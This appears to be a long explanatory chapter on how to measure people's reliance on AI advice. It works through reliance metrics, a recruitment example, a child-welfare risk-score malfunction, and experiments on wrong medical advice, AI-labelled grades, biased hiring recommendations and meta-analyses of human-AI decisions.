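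Asking people how much they rely on a system is a poor substitute for measuring how often they follow its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they relied on the AI more followed its advice more often, but their ratings explained only about 18% of the variation in their behavior.

### One hundred decisions, before and after advice

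Suppose recruiters judge whether each of 100 applicants meets a job's essential requirements. They answer yes or no, see the system's advice, and then give a final answer. Experts who have read every application in full supply the right answers. In the table, the three digits show, in order, whether the first answer, the advice and the final answer were right (1) or wrong (0). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found three views of what counts as reliance. The last three columns use its labels.

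| Pattern | Cases | What happened | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 50 | Advice confirmed a right answer | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| 000 | 6 | Advice confirmed a wrong answer | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| 011 | 18 | Right advice corrected the recruiter | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
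| 010 | 12 | The recruiter rejected right advice | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| 100 | 6 | Wrong advice misled the recruiter | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| 101 | 8 | The recruiter resisted wrong advice | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |

The recruiters were right in 64 cases without advice and 76 with it, while the system was right in 80. Their final answers matched the advice in 80 cases, but in 56 of those they had already given the same answer before seeing it. The advice changed only 24 answers, 18 from wrong to right and 6 from right to wrong.

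The traditional view compares the advice only with the final answer, so it counts 12 of the 20 cases with wrong advice as over-reliance, although in 6 of those 12 the recruiter had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. The appropriateness view, from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), leaves out the 56 cases of initial agreement because nobody can observe whether the person relied on the advice or on themselves. The paper argues that it makes an ethical difference whether an AI led someone into a mistake or the person would have made it anyway.

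The dominance view includes every case and classifies it by whether the technology's influence helped or harmed the decision. Its labels can be confusing because "over-reliance" includes yielding to correct advice. Ten of the 22 experiments took the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view.

The appropriateness view leaves out initial agreement, so it would miss cases where a recruiter is wrong at first and might have noticed the mistake on a second look, but stops looking once the system agrees. Some of the six cases coded 000 could be like this.

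### The main measures and their denominators

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the advice / all cases | 80/100 = 80% |
| Switch fraction | Answers changed to match the advice / cases of initial disagreement | 24/44 = 55% |
| Over-reliance | Wrong advice followed / all wrong advice | 12/20 = 60% |
| Under-reliance | Right advice rejected / all right advice | 12/80 = 15% |
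| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Switches to right advice / cases where the person was first wrong and the advice right | 18/30 = 60% |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Right answers kept / cases where the person was first right and the advice wrong | 8/14 = 57% |

Studies don't always use the same denominator. In their appendix, Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as the number of right answers changed to wrong ones, divided by the number of initial disagreements. By that definition, over-reliance in the example is 14% (6/44) instead of 60%, even though the recruiters' behavior is the same.

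RAIR and RSR are useful only as a pair. A recruiter who never changes an answer has an RSR of 100% and a RAIR of 0%, and one who always gives way has the reverse. Anyone who switches equally often whether the advice is right or wrong will have a RAIR and an RSR that add up to 100%. The excess over 100% therefore measures how well people tell good advice from bad:

discrimination = RAIR + RSR − 100%

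This equals the switch rate when the advice is right minus the switch rate when it is wrong. In the example it is about 17 percentage points.

Adding RAIR and RSR also leads to a different reading of Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, in which 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. In the group that received advice without explanations, RAIR was 29.6% and RSR 71.9%, a total of only 101.5%. People therefore switched almost as often when the advice was wrong (28% of cases) as when it was right (about 30%). Schemmer and colleagues read the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but people mostly kept their first answers in both cases. The group's accuracy fell from 55.5% before the advice to 53.9% after it.

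A change to a system can also improve one measure and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR but lowered RSR, so reporting RAIR alone would have made them look like an improvement.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the loss from relying on advice too much or too little from the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad. A simplified version can be applied to the 100 cases. If the recruiters had switched just as often, but only when the advice was right, they would have corrected 24 mistakes and introduced none, giving 88 right answers instead of 76. They therefore lost 12 right answers by failing to tell good advice from bad. If they had also switched every time the advice would have corrected a mistake, they would have reached 94, so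 they lost another 6 by switching too rarely. People can seldom tell good advice from bad perfectly, so these figures are upper limits on what better use of the advice could achieve.

An earlier experiment on fake hotel reviews measured trust by how often people accepted the system's advice. A reanalysis using the framework found that highlighting influential words and stating the system's accuracy led to similar losses from relying on the advice too much or too little. However, people were better at telling good advice from bad when they knew the system's accuracy.

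Schemmer and colleagues use a stricter test, calling reliance appropriate only if the person and system together perform better than either does alone. The recruiters fail this test because they got 76 answers right, while the system alone got 80.

### Weight of advice

Numerical estimates need a different measure:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

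Suppose an official estimates that 30% of consultation replies oppose a new road. The system says 50%, and the official settles on 36%. The official has moved 6 points across a 20-point gap, so the weight of advice is 6/20, or 0.3, which *Stuck on Suggestions* cites as the usual average in earlier research. A value of 0 means the official ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. The value is negative if they move away from the advice and above 1 if they overshoot it. Raees and Papangelis's appendix inverts the fraction, which would turn 0.3 into 3.3.

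The measure can be calculated without knowing the right answer, so it can't show whether the advice improved the estimate. It is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice. Averages can also be ambiguous, because a mean of 0.5 could come from everyone moving halfway toward the advice or from half the group adopting it and the other half ignoring it.

### What does a 7% rate of automation bias mean?

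*Stuck on Suggestions* applied several of these measures to 28 pathology experts. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then again after a two-week break with an AI's estimates shown. One common form of DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells, so an estimate counted as correct if it was on the right side of that threshold.

The second round produced 560 assessments. In 67 of them, an expert whose original assessment was on the opposite side of the threshold from the AI's switched to the AI's side. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in 38. The study reports an automation bias rate of 7% (38 of 560).

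This figure is a share of all cases, including those where the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start, so it can easily be mistaken for the share of correct judgements that the AI overturned. The same calculation for the 100 recruitment cases gives a rate of 6%, although wrong advice overturned 6 of the 14 correct answers it contradicted (43%). A low rate can therefore mean either that people resist wrong advice or that they rarely receive it.

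The study's other results show how much the choice of measure matters. The experts' average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12 with the AI, even though harmful switches outnumbered helpful ones. This is possible because a larger change, such as from 60% to a more accurate 50%, may not cross the threshold, while a smaller one from 27% to 23% does. The experts had only ten seconds for half the images. There were 19 harmful switches both with and without this time limit, but the average error in those cases was 28 points with the limit and 19 without, so counting switches alone would have missed the effect.

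The experiment can't establish how many of the 38 mistakes the AI caused. Experts' estimates vary, so some would have crossed the threshold in the second round even without advice, and no group repeated the task unaided for comparison.

The same problem affects the study's measures of anchoring. One is a version of weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1:

|final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

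This version of the weight of advice averaged 0.51, but it counts any movement as reliance, even movement away from the advice. If the official in the road example had gone from 30% to 20%, the ordinary weight of advice would be −0.5, while this version gives 0.25. The study also fitted a regression model, which gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.44 and the expert's first estimate a weight of 0.55. The regression accounts for direction but still mixes influence with agreement. A reasonably accurate AI estimate would help to predict an expert's second estimate even if the expert had never seen it, because both depend on what is in the image.

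### Estimating what people would have decided alone

Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed recorded people's answers before and after advice. This method gives a first answer for every case, but asking for it can change how people behave. They may read a job application more carefully because they have to answer first, or they may defend that answer afterwards. The results may therefore not apply to recruiters who normally see the score first.

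Random assignment avoids this problem. One group works with advice and the other without, and the system calculates its advice for both groups but hides it from the second. If two groups of recruiters reproduced the earlier example, the results would be:

| | Right without advice | Right with advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cases where the advice is right | 50 (62.5%) | 68 (85%) | +22.5 points |
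| 20 cases where the advice is wrong | 14 (70%) | 8 (40%) | −30 points |
| All 100 cases | 64 (64%) | 76 (76%) | +12 points |

Without the hidden advice, the organisation would see only the last row and miss the damage in the row above. The design measures average effects, so it can't identify which individual decisions changed. But it works for rankings, where people often have no first answer to record because they never open the files at the bottom.

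If a system makes few mistakes, researchers can deliberately add mistakes to its advice, called seeded errors, or select cases that the system gets wrong. Schemmer and colleagues' classifier was 86% accurate, but they chose the reviews so that its advice was wrong half the time. Both methods produce more data on wrong advice, but people may notice that the advice is poor and trust it less than they would in normal use. Researchers also need a comparison group without advice to show how many of the mistakes people would have made anyway.

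An organisation that wants to introduce a system everywhere can stagger the rollout, with offices starting in random order. Each month, it can compare the offices that have the system with those still waiting. This separates the system's effect from that of changes that affect every office, such as a hiring freeze. The comparison becomes less reliable if staff in the waiting offices change their habits because they know the system is coming.

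### A malfunction in child-welfare screening

A fault in a working system sometimes allows a test of influence that researchers could not run themselves. In August 2016, a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began showing staff a risk score from 1 to 20 when they decided whether to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. The software calculated the score from administrative records, not from text, and staff weighed it against what the caller had told them. The software also flagged the cases with the highest estimated risk that a child would be removed from home, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate those cases.

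A technical fault made some database queries wrongly return zero, so staff saw incorrect scores for some families. After the county disclosed the problem, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff had seen with recalculated ones. The paper notes that deliberately showing staff wrong scores in a randomised trial would have been unethical.

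Staff investigated 66% of all flagged cases, but only 57% of those that should not have been flagged. They also noticed many scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose recalculated score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Staff could do this partly because they could still see the original records, which the fault had not affected.

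Staff would have investigated many of the wrongly flagged families anyway, so the 57% overstates how often wrong flags misled them. Comparing decisions before and after the tool was introduced gives a better idea of its influence. Before, staff investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for a flag, and afterwards 71%. The overall share of reports they investigated stayed at about 45%, so the tool seems to have changed which families they investigated, not how many.

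Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) tested these results in a second paper with the same main title. To check whether the change was part of an existing trend, they ran a placebo test, which looks for an effect when there should be none. They compared 2015 with the first part of 2016, both before the tool existed, and found similar decision patterns. They then fitted a regression model to 23,626 reports, accounting for the month, the staff member and the type of allegation. They found signs of a slight automation bias when the tool wrongly required a supervisor's approval, but the estimate did not reach their threshold for statistical significance.

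Fogliato and colleagues stress that the malfunction, unlike a randomised experiment, did not affect cases at random, so families with wrong scores may have differed from the others in ways that also affected the decision. The recalculated score is also only a prediction, and a family with a low score may still have needed an investigation. Fogliato and colleagues considered comparing cases just above and just below a cutoff, another common method, but rejected it because cases with neighbouring scores could differ in important ways.

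*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyzes transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones. Unlike decision records, transcripts can show when a score enters the discussion, but they don't show what people would have decided without the score.

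### Decisions with no right answer

Calculating RAIR or RSR requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. Nobody can establish that for a recommendation on whether a council should close a street to cars, because the answer depends partly on what the council values. This problem is common when decisions rest on opinions and arguments, but Raees and Papangelis describe measures for such cases as highly underexplored.

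Researchers can measure how far advice shifts people's choices by giving officials the same file about a past or fictional street. Half of the officials would also get a recommendation to close the street, and the other half a recommendation to keep it open. If 70% of the first group and 45% of the second choose closure, changing the recommendation has shifted choices by 25 percentage points.

Advice can also make people's choices more alike. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, use a simple measure of agreement between people who choose between two options:

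c = |n₁ − n₂| / (n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people who choose each option, and c is 0 for an even split and 1 if everyone agrees. If 20 officials split 11 to 9 without advice and 17 to 3 with it, c rises from 0.1 to 0.7. They may have deferred to the system, or it may have raised a good argument that most of them had missed. The measure also misses some kinds of influence. If a majority of 13 to 7 for closure becomes 13 to 7 against, c stays at 0.3, so it is best to report the change in support for each option as well.

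In recruitment, a loss of variety could do harm even if each decision seems reasonable. An applicant whom one recruiter undervalues can normally hope that another will judge them more favorably, but not if every employer follows the same system.

Neither measure shows whether people should have followed the advice. For this, Vardi and Sedoc propose testing how stable the recommendation is. One of their examples asks whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students. The tests are:

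1. Repeat the same question several times.
2. Reword it without changing the decision, for example by swapping the order of the options or asking which is worse.
3. Narrow it, for example to engineering students.
4. Extend it to a broader or related group, such as high-school students.

If the preference changes when the question is repeated or reworded, the recommendation has no support. If it changes only for a narrower group, the support is conditional, and the user should find out which group applies. A recommendation that changes only when the question is extended has basic support, and one that never changes has strong support. Vardi and Sedoc applied this test to seven language models, using 100 questions that had no readily verifiable answer. For all seven models, people tended to agree more on questions where the recommendations had stronger support, and the relationship was statistically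 significant for six.

These tests measure only whether the model's preference is consistent, so a model that always prefers CVs written in its own style could pass all four. Someone also has to assess the model's reasons by checking whether they appear in the source texts and whether the advice leaves out an important objection. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion, so this check is better done by someone who hasn't seen the conclusion.

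An organisation could combine the tests with a measure of influence. If officials follow recommendations that change with the wording as often as they follow stable ones, they are probably not responding to the quality of the advice.

### An assessment that an organisation could run

The override rate, or how often staff reject the system's advice, is the easiest figure to get from existing records, but it doesn't show whether they were right to reject it. In the 100 recruitment cases, the override rate is 20%, the same as the system's error rate, yet 12 of the 20 overrides rejected correct advice. If all 20 had rejected wrong advice, every final answer would have been right, and if all 20 had rejected correct advice, only 60 would have been. Changes over time are just as ambiguous, because a falling override rate could mean that the software has improved or that staff have stopped checking.

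Override rates are informative when they are reported separately for right and wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them. Its overall measure of appropriate reliance rose by 2 to 4 percentage points when people received explanations, but the paper found no evidence that explanations made people better at telling right advice from wrong.

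Getting this split requires right answers, which everyday records rarely contain. An organisation could obtain them as follows:

1. Define the decision and the error that matters most, such as rejecting an applicant who meets every essential requirement.
2. Take a set of closed cases and have at least two experts read the full documents without the system's output. Use the cases on which they agree as the test set. Keep the others for measuring shifts in choice.
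3. Run the system on the test set and record its advice. If it makes too few mistakes, add seeded errors based on ones it has made before, including omissions.
4. Randomly assign reviewers to work with or without advice. Give both groups their usual time limits and access to the original documents.
5. Compare the groups' accuracy separately for right and wrong advice.
6. Adjust the result to the system's real error rate. With the figures from the earlier comparison, a system that is wrong in 5% of real cases would improve accuracy by about 20 percentage points (0.95 × 22.5 − 0.05 × 30).
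7. Ask a few additional reviewers to answer before and after seeing the advice. Their RAIR and RSR help to show whether the problem is too much reliance, too little, or poor discrimination.
8. Look at results for individual reviewers and for different groups of applicants, and repeat the test after major updates.

The adjustment in step 6 assumes that people treat each piece of advice the same way however often the system is wrong. This assumption may be too optimistic, because people are more likely to stop checking a system that is usually right.

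The sample size depends mainly on the number of answers to cases with wrong advice. For a standard test with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

such answers, where p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' accuracy on these cases. Detecting a drop from 70% to 40% takes about 40 answers per group, while a drop from 70% to 55% takes about 160.

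The formula assumes that all answers are independent, but answers from the same reviewer tend to be similar. Because reviewers can also differ considerably from each other, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, studied how closely individual hotline workers' decisions matched the risk scores. A common correction multiplies n by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of relevant answers per reviewer and ρ is the correlation between them. If each reviewer judges 10 cases with wrong advice and ρ is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9. Detecting the larger drop then requires about 8 reviewers per group, and detecting the smaller one requires about 31, so an organisation with a dozen reviewers can detect only very large effects.

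If a fifth of the advice is wrong, each reviewer has to judge 50 cases to see 10 with wrong advice. At a natural error rate of 5%, each would have to judge 200, which is the main reason to use seeded errors. Spreading a larger pool of errors across the reviewers also helps, because if everyone sees the same ten, the result may depend on how obvious those ten are.

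## How often do people follow wrong recommendations in experiments?

Estimates of how often people follow wrong recommendations range from less than a tenth of cases, among the cadets in Kahn and colleagues' study, to about four fifths, among people who consulted the assistant in Shaw and Nave's study. Much of this spread comes from how the experiments were set up, especially how hard the task was, how often the advice was wrong, what consequences a mistake had, and what the researchers compared the result with.

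### Doctors trained to use AI

Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors trained in AI resist wrong advice in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside conventional sources. Half of the doctors got error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, called for clinically significant errors that were subtle but that a trained doctor could identify.

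Three doctors who did not know which group an answer came from graded the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Scores for the leading diagnosis alone were 90.5% and 76.1%. A partly correct answer earned half marks, according to MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, so these scores are not the share of diagnoses that were correct.

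The averages understate the effect of wrong advice because the second group also received three correct recommendations. If these doctors scored 84.9% on the cases with correct advice, they must have scored about 62% on the cases with wrong advice, a drop of 23 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the loss occurred only among them, their scores dropped by about 33 points. Both estimates assume that an error in one case did not make doctors distrust good advice in another. If it did, part of the loss came from under-reliance on correct advice.

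No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether faulty advice is worse than none. In an earlier trial by the same team, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, doctors scored 42.6% with conventional sources alone and 71.4% when they could also use the model. Doctors with AI scored 84.9% in the later trial, so the two trials clearly differed in their doctors, cases, grading or advice, and the 42.6% can't simply serve as a baseline for the later one. If it could, even advice with errors in half the cases would be far better than no advice.

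Baselines differ even more between countries. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a similar American trial with 50 physicians, whose median score was 76% with a language model and 74% without one. If the Pakistani doctors could have scored 74% without help, the flawed advice would not have improved their scores.

### False information or automation bias?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that the trial shows only the ordinary effect of false information. Doctors who look up a misprinted dose in a textbook will also make more mistakes, even if they have no special tendency to favour machines. The trial can't rule this out, because both groups had AI advice and differed only in whether it contained errors. A low score could come from a doctor who didn't check the advice, which would be automation bias, or from one who checked it and found the error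 convincing.

Three comparisons would help to settle the matter, and each answers a different question.

| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| A wrong AI suggestion or no suggestion | Whether faulty advice is worse than none |
| The same wrong suggestion from an AI or from a colleague | Whether people defer to AI in particular |
| The same wrong suggestion when checking is easy or hard | Whether people skip checks that they are able to make |

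*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) compared physicians who could see the software's suggested diagnoses while questioning a simulated patient with physicians who could not. When the software was wrong, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis in 56.9% of cases if they could see the suggestion and in 40.4% if they could not. The first figure alone therefore overstates how often physicians followed wrong advice, because many would have made the same mistake without it. The 16.5-point difference was not statistically significant.

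This also shows a weakness of seeded errors. A model's own mistakes are often ones that people would make unaided, because the same symptom can lead both to the wrong answer. But if researchers invent an error that few doctors would make unaided, almost every doctor who gives that answer has taken it from the advice.

Other studies show that wrong advice can be worse than none. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations made people less accurate than they were without help. Neither result shows that the same advice from a colleague would have done less harm.

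### The same wrong grade from a colleague or an AI

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) compared how 1,339 teachers in Greece responded to a grade attributed to a colleague or to an AI system. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise with five answers, each clearly marked correct or incorrect, and a provisional grade of 5 out of 10. The researchers chose at random which source to name, and the teacher then gave a final grade.

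The provisional grade was always wrong by three points. In the harsh version, four answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8. In the lenient version only one was correct, so the fair grade was 2. Goulas and colleagues measured the remaining error as

gap = |teacher's grade − fair grade|

A teacher who corrected the grade completely had a gap of 0, and one who left it at 5 had a gap of 3.

| Provisional grade | Average gap, colleague's grade | Average gap, AI's grade |
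|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.9 | 1.8 |

Attributing the harsh grade to AI widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjustment for the teachers' characteristics. The exercise and the error were identical, so this is evidence of some extra deference to AI. But the effect is small compared with the error that remained under either label. Teachers corrected just over half of the three-point error when they thought a colleague had made it, and just under half when they thought an AI had. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's objection therefore seems right about most, but not all, of the gap in this task.

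Goulas and colleagues found no significant difference between the labels for lenient grades, but teachers left almost two thirds of the error in place on average, whichever label the grade carried. The confidence interval for the effect of the AI label here runs from −0.63 to 0.41 points, so it includes an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. A combined analysis did find that the label's effect differed between harsh and lenient grades.

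The experiment had no control group that graded the exercise without a provisional grade. A teacher who gave a weak pupil a 4 may have done so to reward effort, and would have given the same grade without any advice. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of the label but not of the advice.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers left the harsh grade unchanged because they thought the AI was competent. In their statistical model, perceived ability accounts for 73% of the label's effect. This explanation is shaky, partly because teachers answered the questions about ability after grading and may have been justifying their decision. The paper also reports that teachers rated AI graders as less able than human ones in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with the model.

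The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. Some of these differences could be due to chance, but they don't support the idea that people who know technology well are more reliable reviewers. The task was also unusually easy to check. Anyone could work out the fair grade by counting five marks, while a recruiter who doubts an AI summary has no similar list to check it against.

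### Biased recommendations in hiring

When several applicants are equally qualified, no single choice between them is wrong, so a system's bias shows only in whom it favours across many choices. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people carry such a bias into their own decisions. The analysis covers 1,526 hiring scenarios completed by 528 people in the United States.

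In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two of the applicants were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. All were men, and their names and membership of student or cultural associations indicated their race. The fifth applicant was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose him.

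Wilson and colleagues tried to make the other four equally good. ChatGPT-4o wrote eight work histories for each of 16 occupations, 40 people rated them, and the researchers kept the four with the most similar ratings.

The researchers simulated the recommendation system so that they could set its bias. For moderate bias, they used the rates at which three real language models had favoured White applicants in a CV-screening test. They also created a reversed version that favoured the other group equally often. With severe bias, the system recommended both applicants from one group and neither from the other. The next table shows the results for well-paid occupations, such as sales engineer and nurse practitioner.

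| Recommendations | Share favouring White applicants | Participants who chose mostly White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards the other group | 0% | 9% |

Participants followed the bias in both directions. Without it, they showed no significant preference for either group, so existing preferences alone do not explain their choices.

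Participants had to choose three people, and the analysis left out anyone who picked the unqualified applicant, so every choice consisted of two people from one group and one from the other. The 90% of choices that were "mostly White" therefore included one applicant from the other group. That group was still at a serious disadvantage. Under severe bias towards White applicants, each White applicant had about a 95% chance of an interview, compared with 55% for each applicant from the other group. With neutral recommendations, each applicant in either group had about a 75% chance.

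The gap between 100% and 90% also doesn't prove that people noticed and resisted the severe bias. The applicants were equally good, so some participants would have had their own reasons to prefer the ones the system didn't recommend. Discarding the trials with the unqualified applicant, about 15% of the total, may also have raised the measured rate of following recommendations, because the system never recommended him.

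Because the CVs were equally good, a participant who couldn't choose between four applicants in four minutes lost nothing by using the recommendation as a tie-breaker. The experiment shows how a system's bias can decide who gets an interview when applicants are close, which is common when software ranks hundreds of people. It can't show whether participants would have passed over a clearly better applicant on the system's recommendation. Most participants also had little or no hiring experience, and no real job was at stake.

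The recommendations changed the choices even of participants who rated them as poor. When the system strongly favoured non-White applicants for well-paid jobs, these participants were about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly White applicants than without recommendations.

About half of the participants took an implicit association test before the hiring task, and the rest took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into paired categories, in this case race and social status. Taking it first raised the selection of Black and Hispanic applicants for well-paid jobs by about 13% and lowered the selection of Asian applicants for low-paid jobs by a similar amount.

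Wilson and colleagues suggest that such tests could make people more resistant to biased AI, but their results don't establish this. The order of the tasks changed how choices differed between well-paid and low-paid jobs, but no individual comparison was statistically significant. Wilson and colleagues also don't report that the test weakened the effect of the recommendations. People's scores on the test did not predict their choices, so it may have worked simply by reminding them of racial stereotypes. Such a reminder might make people resist a system that favours White applicants but more readily follow one that favours the other group.

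### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Participants in the hiring experiment had to choose three people, but people making real decisions can often postpone them, ask for more information or admit that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) measured how AI advice affects the last of these options in five experiments with 3,132 people.

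Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose a model, Step 3.5 Flash, and questions that it almost always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult the model declined 6%. The model sometimes failed to respond, so the second experiment used stored wrong answers instead. In that experiment, people declined 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it.

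The later experiments also measured accuracy. Across the groups without financial incentives, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly on their own and 9.2% when AI advice was available. Some participants must have given up correct answers that they knew or would have reached, because extra guesses can add wrong answers but can't remove right ones. Based on the averages for these groups, wrong answers rose from about 45% of all questions to about 90%. Confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale in the one experiment that asked about it.

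Some participants also earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The next table shows the last two experiments, in which every question came with a reminder of these stakes.

| Condition | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
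| Advice on request, money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Advice shown automatically, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Advice shown automatically, money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With money at stake, people with AI answered more accurately and, when advice was optional, asked for it less often. But they still did much worse than people without AI. The figures imply that those who could request advice lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for those without AI. They could have avoided any loss by declining every question.

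Following the advice may still have been sensible delegation, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it can't have been, because the advice was almost always wrong. Participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions on which the model would fail. A person who can't remember a turtle's colour may reasonably expect an AI to know better, and newer models, including GPT-5.5, answered most of the questions correctly. The experiments measure how people respond to a confident wrong answer that they have no particular reason to suspect. Alessa and colleagues' purchase experiment has a similar limitation, because they selected summaries with extreme changes of tone.

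Marcoccia and colleagues asked only about films, had no comparison group that received the same wrong answers from a person or a search engine, and didn't record whether participants looked the answers up elsewhere. Nobody has tested whether refusals would fall as far if the advice were usually right, as is more common at work. If they did, people's accuracy might rise, but they would no longer notice when the evidence was too thin for any answer.

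### What meta-analyses of human-AI decisions add

Experiments with mostly wrong advice measure how much damage it can do. To learn whether AI helps on balance, researchers combine many experiments in a meta-analysis. The most recent is *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated and self-updating version of a review that Vaccaro and colleagues published in 2024. Both use Hedges' g, which for two groups is roughly

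g = (average with AI − average in the comparison group) / standard deviation

A g of 0.5 counts as a medium-sized effect.

| Comparison | 2024 review | October 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI against the better of the person and the AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

A g of 0.53 means that a randomly chosen person with AI would outperform a randomly chosen person without it about 65% of the time, if scores are normally distributed. But on average, people working with AI did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The recruiters in the earlier example fit this pattern.

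Over-reliance can't explain that loss when the AI is better than the person. Someone who followed every recommendation would score the same as the system, so someone who scores lower must have rejected right advice more often than wrong advice. The recruiters rejected 12 correct recommendations and 8 wrong ones, so they finished four answers behind the system. In the 2024 data, people working with a stronger AI also usually scored below it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the combination of person and AI fell behind the AI by 0.54 in those experiments, but beat the person by 0.46 when the person was stronger. So people seem to have used weaker systems fairly well and overruled stronger ones too often.

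The results behind these averages vary widely. *AutoAnalysis* includes 1,955 effect sizes for the comparison with people alone but only 171 for the comparison with the better of the two, since few experiments also tested the AI by itself. In both cases, more than 90% of the variation between results was due to something other than chance. Because the experiments differ so much, their average is a poor guide to what will happen in a particular recruitment office.

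*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), a meta-analysis of systems that explain their advice, found larger gains in studies with a higher risk of bias. Most experiments give people little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 studies behind the 2024 review and found tentative evidence that people and AI together performed better when participants learned whether their decisions had been right. Few of the studies had been designed to test this, so other differences between them may explain the result.

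Advice can improve accuracy on average and still make some decisions worse. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot whose advice the researchers had not altered. Accuracy improved for 65 students and got worse for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same did, so they apparently knew that it had changed their minds but not whether the change was for the better. The study had no comparison group that reconsidered the case without AI, so some of the changes may have come from taking a second look.

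### Why the results differ so much

Comparing experiments can suggest why people follow wrong advice more in some than in others, but comparisons within a single experiment are stronger evidence. People relied less on wrong answers when they were offered money in the film experiments, and when they were offered money and given feedback in Shaw and Nave's puzzles. Both results fit the effort explanation.

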